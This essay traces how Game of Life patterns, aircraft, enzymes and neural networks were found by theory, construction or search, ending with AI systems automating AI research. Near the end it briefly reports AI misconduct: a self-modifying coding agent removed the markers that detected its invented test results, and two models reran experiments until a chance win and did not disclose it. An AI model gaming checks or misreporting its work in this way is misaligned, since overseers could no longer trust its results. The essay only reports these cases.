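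Luck and design both contributed to the first glider gun, from November 1970. The glider itself had appeared by chance in the R pentomino, and at tick 785 of the same pattern people noticed a shape they called the queen bee. After 15 ticks, a queen bee reappears facing the other way and leaves a motionless "beehive" behind it. After 15 more, it is back where it started, but it then hits the first beehive and breaks up. As Brown, Karpovich and colleagues (2023) describe in *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic*, a two-by-two block in the right place destroys a beehive and survives, so a queen bee with a block at each end shuttles back and forth forever. Bill Gosper's group at MIT then placed two queen bees so that they interact every 30 ticks and release a glider each time. Within two weeks, both the MIT group and Conway's had shown that Life is universal.

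Enthusiasts found two similar guns within a year, but no more until 1990. They knew of four spaceships (patterns that travel) in 1970 and soon found a couple of variants, but no others until 1989. Wolfram attributes these gaps to computational irreducibility, which meant that people couldn't predict which spaceships exist and had to search for them.

That may explain why reasoning alone didn't find them, but it doesn't explain why the gap ended in 1989. According to *Searching for Spaceships*, that year Dean Hickerson wrote the first program to go beyond brute force. Brown and colleagues explain that it filled in a pattern cell by cell, for every tick of the cycle at once, and checked each choice against Life's rules both forwards and backwards in time. As soon as a choice meant that a cell could not repeat on schedule, the program abandoned every pattern that included that choice. Hickerson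 ran it on an Apple II, a home computer, so much of his success came from making better use of rules that everyone already knew.

Some of the delay also came from the people looking for patterns. Wolfram notes that by the end of the 1970s enthusiasts felt they had already made the easy discoveries. Brown and colleagues found that people already had the parts for patterns that repeat every 18, 36 or 40 ticks, and could have built these patterns sooner had they combined the parts.

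### A reflector that had to exist

An oscillator is a pattern that stays in place and repeats after a fixed number of ticks, called its period. Enthusiasts long wondered whether Life has oscillators of every period. A stable reflector would help. It turns a glider through 90 degrees and then returns to its original, motionless state. Gliders could circulate around a loop of reflectors, and changing the size of the loop would change the period.

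People knew from the earliest days of Conway's Game of Life that a stable reflector must exist, although nobody had built one. Their argument relied on patterns that can carry out any computation and build almost any other pattern. A glider would hit a cluster of motionless objects and set off collisions that built such a pattern, which would then send out a glider at a right angle, rebuild the original cluster and destroy itself. This showed that Life has oscillators of all but finitely many periods, but the reflector it described was absurdly large.

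The first explicit reflector needed 4,840 ticks to recover before it could take another glider. Builders reduced this to 850 and then to 444. According to LifeWiki's *Snark* article, Dietrich Leithner discovered a much faster reaction in about 1998, but it destroyed a block without replacing it. In 2013, Mike Playle wrote a search program that found a motionless object that could restore the block. The resulting reflector, the Snark, has 52 live cells and recovers in 43 ticks. Wolfram describes the part the search found as hard to explain.

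Ordinary arithmetic then covers every period from 43 upwards. Put four Snarks at the corners of a tilted rectangle whose sides are *n* and *m* diagonal steps long. A glider takes four ticks per step and each Snark delays it by two, so a full lap takes

$$4(2n+2m) + 4 \times 2 = 8(n+m+1)\ \text{ticks}.$$

With eight evenly spaced gliders on the loop, each reaches the next one's position after *n* + *m* + 1 ticks, so the pattern repeats with that period. The builder sets the period by choosing *n* and *m*.

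Shorter periods had to be found one at a time. By July 2023, programs had found the last two, periods 19 and 41, by trying different arrangements of stable objects around an active pattern. But enthusiasts made the first period-23 oscillator by hand in 2019. They started with a pattern that failed only because it pushed a beehive one cell out of place, and added a second copy of the pattern to push the beehive back.

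Theory, construction and search each contributed to finding the reflector. The existence argument showed that a reflector was possible, Leithner's reaction reduced the problem to one missing part, and a computer search found that part. Because brains exist, AI builders know that general intelligence is possible, but they have nothing as precise as Leithner's missing part to search for.

### What each method is good at

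Wolfram's comparison of long-lived patterns shows that construction can produce far longer-lived patterns than random search. The goal is a pattern that survives as long as possible before every cell dies. A search of nearly 10¹⁶ random patterns in a 16-by-16 box found one that lasts 1,413 ticks. In 2022, builders constructed one in a 32-by-32 box that lasts 30,274 ticks. A year later they built one measuring 116 by 86 and proved that it dies, but only after more than 17↑↑↑3 ticks. This number is a power tower of 17s whose height is itself a power tower of seventeen 17s.

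Nobody could check that last result by running the pattern. People know it will die because they built it from parts they understand. Understanding matters less for the Snark, because running it through one reflection shows that it returns to its starting state. Life has no randomness, so this single test proves that the Snark will work every time a glider arrives in the same way, as long as the Snark has had time to recover. Testing can therefore replace understanding when a short test covers everything that matters, but no such test exists for a general intelligence.

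Wolfram also tried a simple form of evolution. He started with random 16-by-16 patterns, changed cells at random and kept changes that made the pattern live longer. Lifetimes rose in sudden jumps and became fairly long, but he couldn't find an understandable mechanism or separate working parts in the results. Patterns found by search are often like this too. For example, the smallest period-16 oscillator in his comparison works only as a whole, while the first known ones had many parts that worked independently. Thompson's circuit was much like this, since it depended on cells that were disconnected.

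People can control something they don't understand by surrounding it with things they do understand. In Conway's Game of Life, an "eater" is a small pattern that can absorb a collision and recover. Two R pentominoes placed among four eaters seem to behave randomly, but the eaters confine them, and the whole arrangement repeats every 129 ticks.

Wolfram concluded from the descriptions of recently recorded patterns that search has become the dominant method. *Evolution of Spots and Stripes in Cellular Automata* (2025) describes almost the opposite trend, from saving whatever emerged from random starts to engineering patterns in teams. Both may be right, because a program can find many small patterns while a team spends months on a large one. *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009) describes a large pattern that no random search would find, a block of about 4 million cells that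 acts as a single cell of another automaton and takes 35,328 ticks to simulate one of that automaton's ticks.

This record is unusually complete, but it contains only patterns that somebody thought worth naming. It leaves out most failed searches and abandoned designs, so we can't use it to estimate how often either method succeeds or how much work a success takes. Goals that are easy to state and check, such as repeating every 19 ticks, are also overrepresented. Searches often produced patterns with unusual growth, but enthusiasts mostly ignored these because they saw no use for them. Like the hardness proofs, the record shows that people can engineer a system whose behaviour they can't predict in general. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because Life's builders can inspect every cell, repeat any experiment exactly and start again whenever they like.

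### The Wright brothers

People cite the aeroplane both as a triumph of tinkering and as a triumph of science. Wilbur and Orville Wright began with an equation that earlier experimenters had used:

$$\text{lift} = k \times S \times V^2 \times C.$$

*S* is the area of the wing and *V* is its speed through the air. *C* depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The Wrights took values of *C* from a table by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. The constant *k* converts speed into pressure, and its usual value, 0.005, dated from the eighteenth century.

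The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Either the air-pressure coefficient *k* or the lift coefficient *C* could have been wrong, and test flights could not easily show which. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel with a balance that compared the lift on a model wing with the force of the same wind on flat plates. Because *k* and the wind speed affected both sides equally, they cancelled out and left *C*. The brothers tried as many as 200 small wings and measured several dozen carefully.

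The Wright brothers learned that Lilienthal's table was fairly accurate for his wing shape but not for theirs, and that long, narrow wings work better than short, broad ones. They settled on about 0.0033 for the pressure coefficient *k*, which alone reduced every lift prediction by a third. Their 1902 glider flew much as they had calculated. They found no usable theory of propellers, so they treated a propeller as a rotating wing and applied their wind-tunnel measurements to it. They made their first powered flights in December 1903.

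The mathematics that explains lift was developed at about the same time, but the Wrights did not use it. Martin Kutta in 1902 and Nikolai Joukowski in 1906 related lift to the circulation of air around a wing. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl described the thin layer of slowed air at a surface, which is essential to understanding drag and stalling. He did not publish his theory of why long wings are more efficient until 1918.

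The Wrights did not need to know why a wing lifts, but their search was guided by an equation. From it they knew which quantities to measure and how to apply the results from a model a few inches long to a full-sized machine. The equation is a coarse-grained description of how air pushes on a wing. Their work was close to the programme of planned experiments that Loosemore recommended, but they had the large advantage that someone had already found the right variables.

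### Enzymes

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and each one is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. In the 1980s, many chemists hoped to improve enzymes by rational design, which means working out from an enzyme's structure which amino acids to change. They could seldom predict the effects well enough. Frances Arnold of Caltech turned to directed evolution instead. She made random changes to the gene for an enzyme, had bacteria produce the variants, tested them, and started the next round from the best. She received a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

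In 1993, Keqin Chen and Arnold reported modifying subtilisin E, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins, to work in a solvent called DMF, which almost disables the natural version. They began with a variant that had four helpful changes, and three rounds of mutation and testing added six more. In 60% DMF, the final enzyme was 256 times as efficient as the natural one.

Subtilisin E has 275 amino acids, so there are about 3.5 × 10³⁰ ways to change ten of them. Chen and Arnold could test only a tiny fraction of these, and succeeded because they could keep improvements as they found them. They didn't need to know why each change helped, but they did need an enzyme that already carried out the right reaction and a quick test of how well it worked in the solvent.

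Computational design has since taken over part of this work. One example is the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction that chemists use as a test case. In 2008, David Baker's group at the University of Washington used a computer to design enzymes for it, but they were weak. Directed evolution then raised the efficiency of one of them more than 200-fold, to 2,600 on the standard scale. In 2025, Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute reported a computer-designed enzyme that scored 12,700 without any rounds of mutation and screening. Redesigning one position that earlier designers had considered essential raised the score above 100,000, which is comparable to natural enzymes.

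This is an advance for design, but it doesn't mean chemists can derive an enzyme from first principles. Fleishman's group assembled its enzymes from fragments of natural proteins, which evolution had already tested. Other designers use neural networks trained on large collections of known protein structures, and nobody can fully explain how these networks make their predictions. Designers still generate many candidates and discard most, but they now use computers for much of the testing that once required a laboratory. Directed evolution remains useful when the calculations aren't accurate enough.

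### Proposals for "complexity engineering"

Some researchers have wanted to make this kind of work a discipline. Wolfram (1986), in *Approaches to Complexity Engineering*, observed that conventional engineers specify how every component will behave and keep the whole system simple enough to predict. He proposed specifying only the overall behaviour and letting the components organise themselves to produce it.

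Wolfram's main example has two grids, one above the other. Each cell of the upper grid stays fixed and determines which rule the cell below it follows. The user places an input, such as a distorted image, on the lower grid and lets it run until it stops changing. If the lower grid reaches the same final state from every distorted version of an image, the system has recognised the image. Wolfram compared this to a ball that rolls to the bottom of the same valley from many starting points, and thought such a system could tolerate errors and broken parts that would ruin an ordinary program.

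The engineer's task is to find an upper grid that produces the right final states. Wolfram pointed out two obstacles. First, an upper grid holds a limited amount of information. If each lower cell has *k* possible states and there are *q* rules to choose from, one upper grid can fully specify only about log *q* / log *k* arbitrary final states, however large the grids are. With two states and two rules, it can specify only one. Second, finding an exact solution is NP-hard in general, so it may require testing almost every possible upper grid.

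He therefore recommended approximate search, in which the engineer starts with some arrangement, makes small changes and keeps the improvements, with enough randomness to escape dead ends. He thought the best system would learn from examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the upper grid until inputs lead to the right outputs. Researchers were already training neural networks in a similar way. By 2002, Wolfram had become more pessimistic about guided search, writing in *A New Kind of Science* that simple programs do so many unexpected things that exhaustive search is essentially the only way to find what one wants. The history of Life contradicts this, since Hickerson's program had already succeeded in 1989 by ruling out most possibilities without testing them.

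Buchli and Santini (2005), in *Complexity Engineering*, used the history of control engineering as a model. James Watt completed his governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, in 1788, and engineers improved such devices by trial and error. Nobody analysed their stability mathematically until the mid-1800s. From the mathematics, engineers learned that the same problems affect every system that corrects itself through feedback, and eventually which goals were impossible. Buchli and Santini thought complexity engineering was still at the trial-and-error stage.

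They also described what they called the self-organization–specification trade-off. Suppose that *N* variables describe a system, and that the engineer constrains *N*<sub>c</sub> of them and leaves the other *N*<sub>u</sub> free, so that

$$N_c + N_u = N.$$

If an engineer constrains nearly all of a system's degrees of freedom, the system behaves as designed but can't organise itself or adapt. Digital circuits are like this because strong voltages overwhelm anything their electrons might do otherwise. If the engineer constrains very few, the system may adapt well but do something useless or harmful. The tobacco mosaic virus shows that a loosely constrained system can succeed. Its 2,130 identical protein units can be separated in a test tube and then reassemble into a working virus without anyone putting each one in place.

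Buchli and Santini proposed this principle but had not yet demonstrated it in a model. Counting variables is also a crude measure of control, because some variables matter far more than others. For example, four eaters can control the long-run behaviour of two R pentominoes without fixing what happens at each tick, because they are placed where the activity would otherwise escape.

The proposal's useful advice is to constrain the variables that matter for safety and leave the others free. Wilson wanted to do this with an AI's goals, though he hoped for proof. Buchli and Santini expected only statistical guarantees, and pointed out that people have long relied on plants, cattle and electricity without fully understanding them. But farmers had thousands of years to learn how cattle behave, and could usually survive their mistakes.

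## How today's AI systems were found: theory, trial and automated search

People rely on neural networks without fully understanding them, as farmers long relied on cattle. A large network has many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random weights and search for better ones by gradient descent. All the leading AI systems of 2026 were found this way.

### Following the slope

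A network with only one weight, *w*, is enough to show how it works. The network multiplies its input by *w*, and it has a single example to learn from: when the input is 2, the output should be 6. Its error is the square of the difference between the output it gives and the right one:

$$E = (2w - 6)^2.$$

The derivative, or slope, is the rate at which the error changes as *w* changes:

$$\frac{dE}{dw} = 8(w - 3).$$

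If *w* starts at 0, the error is 36 and the slope is −24, so raising *w* reduces the error. The trainer multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate, here 0.05, and moves *w* downhill by that amount.

| Step | *w* | Error | Slope | Change to *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 | +1.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12.96 | −14.4 | +0.72 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 4.67 | −8.64 | +0.43 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 1.68 | −5.18 | +0.26 |
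| 4 | 2.61 | 0.60 | −3.11 | +0.16 |

Each step covers 40% of the remaining distance to 3, the right answer. At a learning rate of 0.25, *w* would jump back and forth between 0 and 6 forever, and at any higher rate it would get further from 3 with every step.

Nobody can solve directly for GPT-3's 175 billion weights the way one solves 2*w* = 6, so training has to search for them. A trainer could measure how the error changes with each weight by nudging one weight at a time and running the network again, but this would take 175 billion runs for a single step. Backpropagation calculates all these slopes together, using roughly as much computation as three runs.

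The search also depends on a score that rewards very small improvements. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text and score it by the probability it gave to the actual next word. Raising that probability from 1% to 1.1% counts as progress. If they counted only correct guesses, the slope would be zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the weights rarely turns a wrong guess into a right one. Thompson had the same trouble with his tone circuit until he replaced a threshold with a graded score.

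After this stage, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the choices that tended to earn a reward.

Apart from rounding, the slopes are exact for the examples used in each step, but they show only how to reduce the error slightly from the current position. No developer has used them to predict that a model will be able to translate or write programs. Loosemore was right that nobody would derive such a system's abilities from the rules for its parts, but the search that produced those abilities relies on exact mathematics, so theory helped more than he expected.

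### Where the components came from

Gradient descent needs a network to work on, and the design of modern networks has a mixed history.

**Backpropagation** came from theory. It starts from the error and applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through a calculation. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970 while studying how rounding errors build up in computer programs, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks a few years later. Both did so well before the famous 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

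Calculus gave Rumelhart and his colleagues the slopes, but it didn't guarantee that following them would lead to a good solution. A search that only goes downhill can get stuck in a dip far above the lowest point. They acknowledged this, but said that in their experience it very rarely did much harm. In 2014, Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that bad dips should be rare in large networks. Put simply, a dip must curve upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a flat point in a network with only 100 weights would be a dip about once in 10³⁰ cases. Real networks don't satisfy those assumptions exactly, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a proof, and it came 28 years after the experiments.

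**Residual connections** began with a 2015 experiment in which Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research found that a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one, even on the training examples. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 20 layers and using the other 36 to pass the signal on unchanged. So better weights existed, but gradient descent was failing to find them.

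Their remedy was to make passing the signal on the default. An ordinary layer turns its input *x* into *F*(*x*), but a residual layer gives

$$y = x + F(x),$$

so it has to learn only what to add. With this change they trained a network of 152 layers, which won that year's ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs.

He and his colleagues knew from a short argument that better results were possible, and their experiments showed that adding *x* worked, but they didn't know exactly what problem it had fixed. Textbooks often say it works because it keeps slopes from shrinking as they multiply from layer to layer. If each of 50 layers multiplies the slope by 0.9, only about 0.5% of it reaches the first layer, whereas adding *x* gives the slope a path along which it doesn't shrink. But He and his colleagues had checked the slopes in their ordinary deep networks and found them to be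 a healthy size, so they left the cause of the trouble for later study.

**The transformer** is the design behind nearly all large language models. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published it in 2017 as a faster way to translate. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, which made poor use of hardware that can do many calculations at once. Some of these networks used "attention", which lets a network draw on whichever other words are relevant. Vaswani's group kept attention and removed the word-by-word reading.

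In a transformer, each word has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. The network multiplies one word's query by another word's key, number by number, and adds up the products to score how relevant the second word is to the first. The transformer's designers used theory to scale these scores. If each list holds 64 independent numbers, typically about 1 in size, a score is typically about √64 = 8 in size. The next operation turns differences between scores into ratios, and a lead of 8 becomes a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. Nearly all the attention would then go to one word, and small changes to the scores would barely affect the output, leaving the network little to learn from. The designers therefore divided every score by 8.

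The transformer's designers settled most of the rest of its design by comparing versions. A model with eight sets of queries and keys, for instance, translated better than a model with one set and slightly better than a model with 32. In 2020, Noam Shazeer, one of the designers, tried several new versions of another part of the transformer and found that some worked better. He offered no explanation, and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

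**Hyperparameter transfer** is the strongest candidate for an achievement of theory. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training starts. Developers find good values by trying many, but training a very large model many times is too expensive, and values that suit a small model often fail in a bigger one.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a unit adds up *n* inputs, each about 1 in size, and one training step moves every weight by 0.001 in the helpful direction. The unit's output then changes by 0.001*n*, which is 1 for a thousand inputs and 10 for ten thousand. To keep the change at 1 in the wider network, the trainer must make the steps a tenth as large. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues derived corrections like this for each kind of layer by studying networks whose width grows without limit. In 2022 they reported tuning a model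 with 40 million weights and using the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model.

This successful theory is coarse-grained because it describes the typical size of the signals in a network but not what they mean. Yang and his colleagues still had to find the small model's settings by experiment. They also learned from experiments, not from the derivation, that the settings usually carry over to deeper networks and longer training. Scaling laws, which are used to forecast a model's error from its size and data, are curves fitted to experimental results.

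These four components are all successes, so they can't show how many other ideas failed, or how many of the failures had good theories behind them.

### "Alchemy"

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, attacked this way of working in an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Synced (2017) quotes his main charge: "Machine learning has become alchemy." He granted that alchemists had made real discoveries, such as how to work metal and make glass. But they had also believed they could turn lead into gold, and he did not want systems that affect people's health and politics to depend on alchemy.

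One of his examples was batch normalization, a technique from 2015 that makes training much faster by repeatedly rescaling the signals inside a network. Its inventors said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in the signals reaching each layer as earlier layers learn. Rahimi complained that researchers repeated this explanation without establishing that it was true. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested it by adding random noise after the rescaling, which made the signals shift more than they do in an ordinary network. The network still trained about as well as it did without the noise, so the inventors' explanation seems to be wrong.

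Yann LeCun, who had founded Facebook's AI laboratory, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that understanding is good, but so is inventing new methods, and that in the history of technology the devices have almost always come before the theory. He also recalled that machine-learning researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade, despite good results, because nobody could prove that they would work. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from his remark about people who use only the methods they understand.

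LeCun is right that the deepest theories came after the inventions they explain. The Wright brothers flew before anyone had published a full account of why wings lift. But they had an equation and careful measurements, which is roughly what Rahimi meant by simple theorems and simple experiments. Another researcher, in the blog post *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), thought LeCun had ended up arguing against points Rahimi did not make.

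LeCun and Rahimi were partly answering different questions. LeCun was defending a way of finding techniques, and batch normalization supports him, since a false explanation of why it worked did not harm the search. Rahimi was more worried about relying on what people find. Windows on Theory compares machine learning to cryptography before cryptography had a mathematical foundation. That comparison favours Rahimi, because the inventor of a cipher can test it for years and still not know whether a cleverer opponent will break it.

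### The Bitter Lesson

LeCun defended tricks that lack a theory. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, went further and argued that much of what researchers know is a handicap. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that is now the best-known statement of the case for search, he argued that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that use computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to assume that the amount of computation is fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. That helps for a while, until a simpler method running on a bigger computer outperforms theirs.

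Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, which won at chess through massive search. He says its victory dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. He describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that the contents of minds in general are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so builders should stop looking for simple ways to describe them and build in only the methods that can discover them. He names two such methods, search and learning.

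Sutton's view combines parts of both positions from the mailing lists. Like Loosemore, he thought nobody would write down the contents of a mind from first principles, but he expected a few general principles to be enough to produce one.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people were still contributing their understanding, but in a different place. Image-recognition networks, for example, succeeded partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in the frame. Even the chess computer Deep Blue judged positions by thousands of features that people had chosen. The origins of the transformer and of residual connections support Brooks up to a point. But those designs contain assumptions about how networks learn, and hardly any about grammar or what objects look like, so they fit Sutton's lesson better than Deep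 Blue does.

Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, accepts that more computation and data will eventually work, but objects that present methods need enormous numbers of examples and a great deal of energy. Bennett also predicted that models like GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty, because few examples of anything novel exist. Later models have solved research problems in mathematics that had defeated people, which is strong evidence against that prediction, though the objection about the number of examples still stands. When the economist Brad DeLong reposted Sutton's essay in 2025, he asked what range of problems its lesson applies to, which the essay leaves open.

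Sutton himself has doubts about language models, the most famous supposed example. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use huge amounts of computation but also take in a huge amount of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. By contrast, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* argued in November 2026 that scale explains nearly every advance since GPT-2, and that AI research will be the next craft that scale replaces.

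### Searching for learning methods

Researchers have been trying for years to automate the discovery of learning methods. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) began with empty programs and a set of basic mathematical operations. A computer changed the programs at random and kept those that learned best. When the examples came from "teacher" neural networks with random weights, the search produced neural networks trained by gradient descent. On tasks made from small photographs, it also produced something like dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising quirks of the data. On tasks that called for fast learning, it produced programs that lowered their learning rate over time.

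Evolutionary search therefore found gradient descent without being given it, which is good evidence that search can discover the method. But people had already invented everything important that the search found, and they had chosen the operations and the tasks.

Oh, Hessel and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied gradient descent to the same problem in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). An ordinary reinforcement-learning rule is a set of equations that specify how an agent should change after each experience. The group used gradient descent to learn such a rule from toy environments, and the rule then achieved some success in Atari video games that were not part of its training. The learned rule included a substitute for the value function, an estimate of future reward that most human-designed rules depend on.

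Their successor system, *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), was much stronger. It replaced the equations with a second neural network, the meta-network, which starts out random. Many agents play different games, and the meta-network determines how they all learn. The computer works out how a slight change to the meta-network would have affected the rewards the agents later earned, then adjusts the meta-network to increase those rewards. Gradient descent thus searches for a better way to learn while the agents use the current one. Each agent also makes some predictions whose meaning the researchers left undefined, so that the search could find what was worth predicting.

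They trained Disco57 on 57 Atari games, where it outperformed every existing rule. It also did well on two sets of games it had not trained on. They then added those sets to the training to produce Disco103, and performance rose with the number and variety of games. After the search, the researchers examined the unlabelled predictions and found that some were predictions of large rewards. The Game of Life's gliders were also found by search first and explained afterwards.

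*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) notes that finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips, and that finding Disco57 took about 34 billion steps of play. Working independently and with far less computation, Gaspard tested whether the games could be random too. Neural networks with random weights generated the dynamics and rewards, and Gaspard kept 16 games in which a standard learner could beat a simple repeated pattern of moves. After 225 million steps, the discovered rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, but it lost to DQN, a standard human-designed method, on all six of the human-made games. Disco103 lost to DQN on four of those six, although Gaspard's small networks and short training runs were very different from the conditions it was built for.

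Gaspard had the resources for only one discovery run, so nobody knows whether a longer one would close the gap. The random games also reward every step and end after 128 steps, which may leave out problems that require patience. In Acrobot, one of the human-made games, an agent has to swing back and forth to build momentum before it can reach the goal. The choice of games determines which intermediate solutions the search can build on.

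### Language models as the source of variation

More recent systems use a language model to propose the changes. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model rewrites parts of some of the better ones and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. A random mutation nearly always breaks a program. Because the model was trained on a great deal of code, many more of its changes are at least sensible, which gives the search something like an engineer's experience but not a theory.

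AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best known method of this general kind had needed 49. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists practical uses, including scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits. One of AlphaEvolve's improvements sped up the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by about 1%. According to a summary of *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, AlphaEvolve has also produced new learning rules that beat the best existing ones for games with hidden information.

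This kind of search depends on a good evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing what the search did with their first attempt.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is an especially direct test of search against derivation. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the new version would do better. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build one until capable language-model agents appeared. The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the requirement for proof and tests each new version instead.

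*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with a coding agent, which is a language model surrounded by software that lets it do things such as read files and run programs. The agent edits this software, and the system tests the result on programming problems. The system keeps an archive of working agents, including some that aren't the best, and chooses agents from it to produce the next versions. Over 80 rounds, the score on a test of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

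These gains are large, but neither the language model nor the procedure for choosing parents ever changed. In one experiment, the researchers asked an agent to stop inventing results for tests it had not run, and it got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect invented results. A proof of improvement would have required a definition of improvement, though a badly chosen definition could have had the same loophole.

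Later systems can change some of the parts that were previously fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* names two that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. This suits a search in which a change that lowers performance sometimes leads to later improvement, as in Avida, where a change that halved a program's fitness led to EQU.

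### Can AI systems replace the researchers?

If AI systems could do all of AI research, including coming up with the ideas, the search for better designs would no longer need human understanding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested this in October for the research group Epoch AI. The test used a recent human-made training method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had never seen this method. Each model got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

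GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Its method seems to be adapted from earlier ones. Fable 5's technique gave no real improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and neither disclosed this clearly in its write-up.

Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better, but still did not match its performance. This suggests that models are limited by their ability to implement ideas as well as to come up with them. But the test covers only one discovery, which researchers presumably chose because it had worked. A fairer comparison would include the many human projects that find nothing in the same amount of time.

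Other tests also found that agents have trouble with open-ended work. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents proposed directions that impressed the original researchers but abandoned them on the basis of poor data, and the researchers rejected both resulting papers. Agents do better when success is easy to measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Earlier models had mostly adjusted existing settings, but Fable contributed new ideas.

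The companies' own records show agents taking over a growing share of the work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
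|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. The article also reports where the researchers' ideas came from, which is more relevant to the question of understanding. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One took credit for the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

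The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a stronger claim from Anthropic, which said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in incremental work. OpenAI and Anthropic were each describing their own work, and they were probably counting different things. People may also still have made the most important decisions, even if they made few of them.

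### What the systems can do, and what to call it

Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it. Earlier, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania had used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to disprove a conjecture about a widely used statistical method. The previous model had failed after about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*.

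Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, though people still set the priorities. AI systems do much worse on ordinary freelance work. Import AI (2026) reports that on the Remote Labor Index, a test of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, the best model succeeded in 16.1% of projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% nine months earlier.

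People who agree on these results still disagree about whether they amount to general intelligence. If the term means solving hard problems in many fields, a single model that can prove theorems, write software and discuss law in dozens of languages has a strong claim to it. Bennett uses a stricter definition, under which a general intelligence must adapt at least as broadly as a human scientist while using limited data and energy. François Chollet, whom Bennett cites, likewise judges a system by how well it picks up new skills. By those standards, the failures in open-ended research and the huge amount of text needed to train a model matter more than the theorems.

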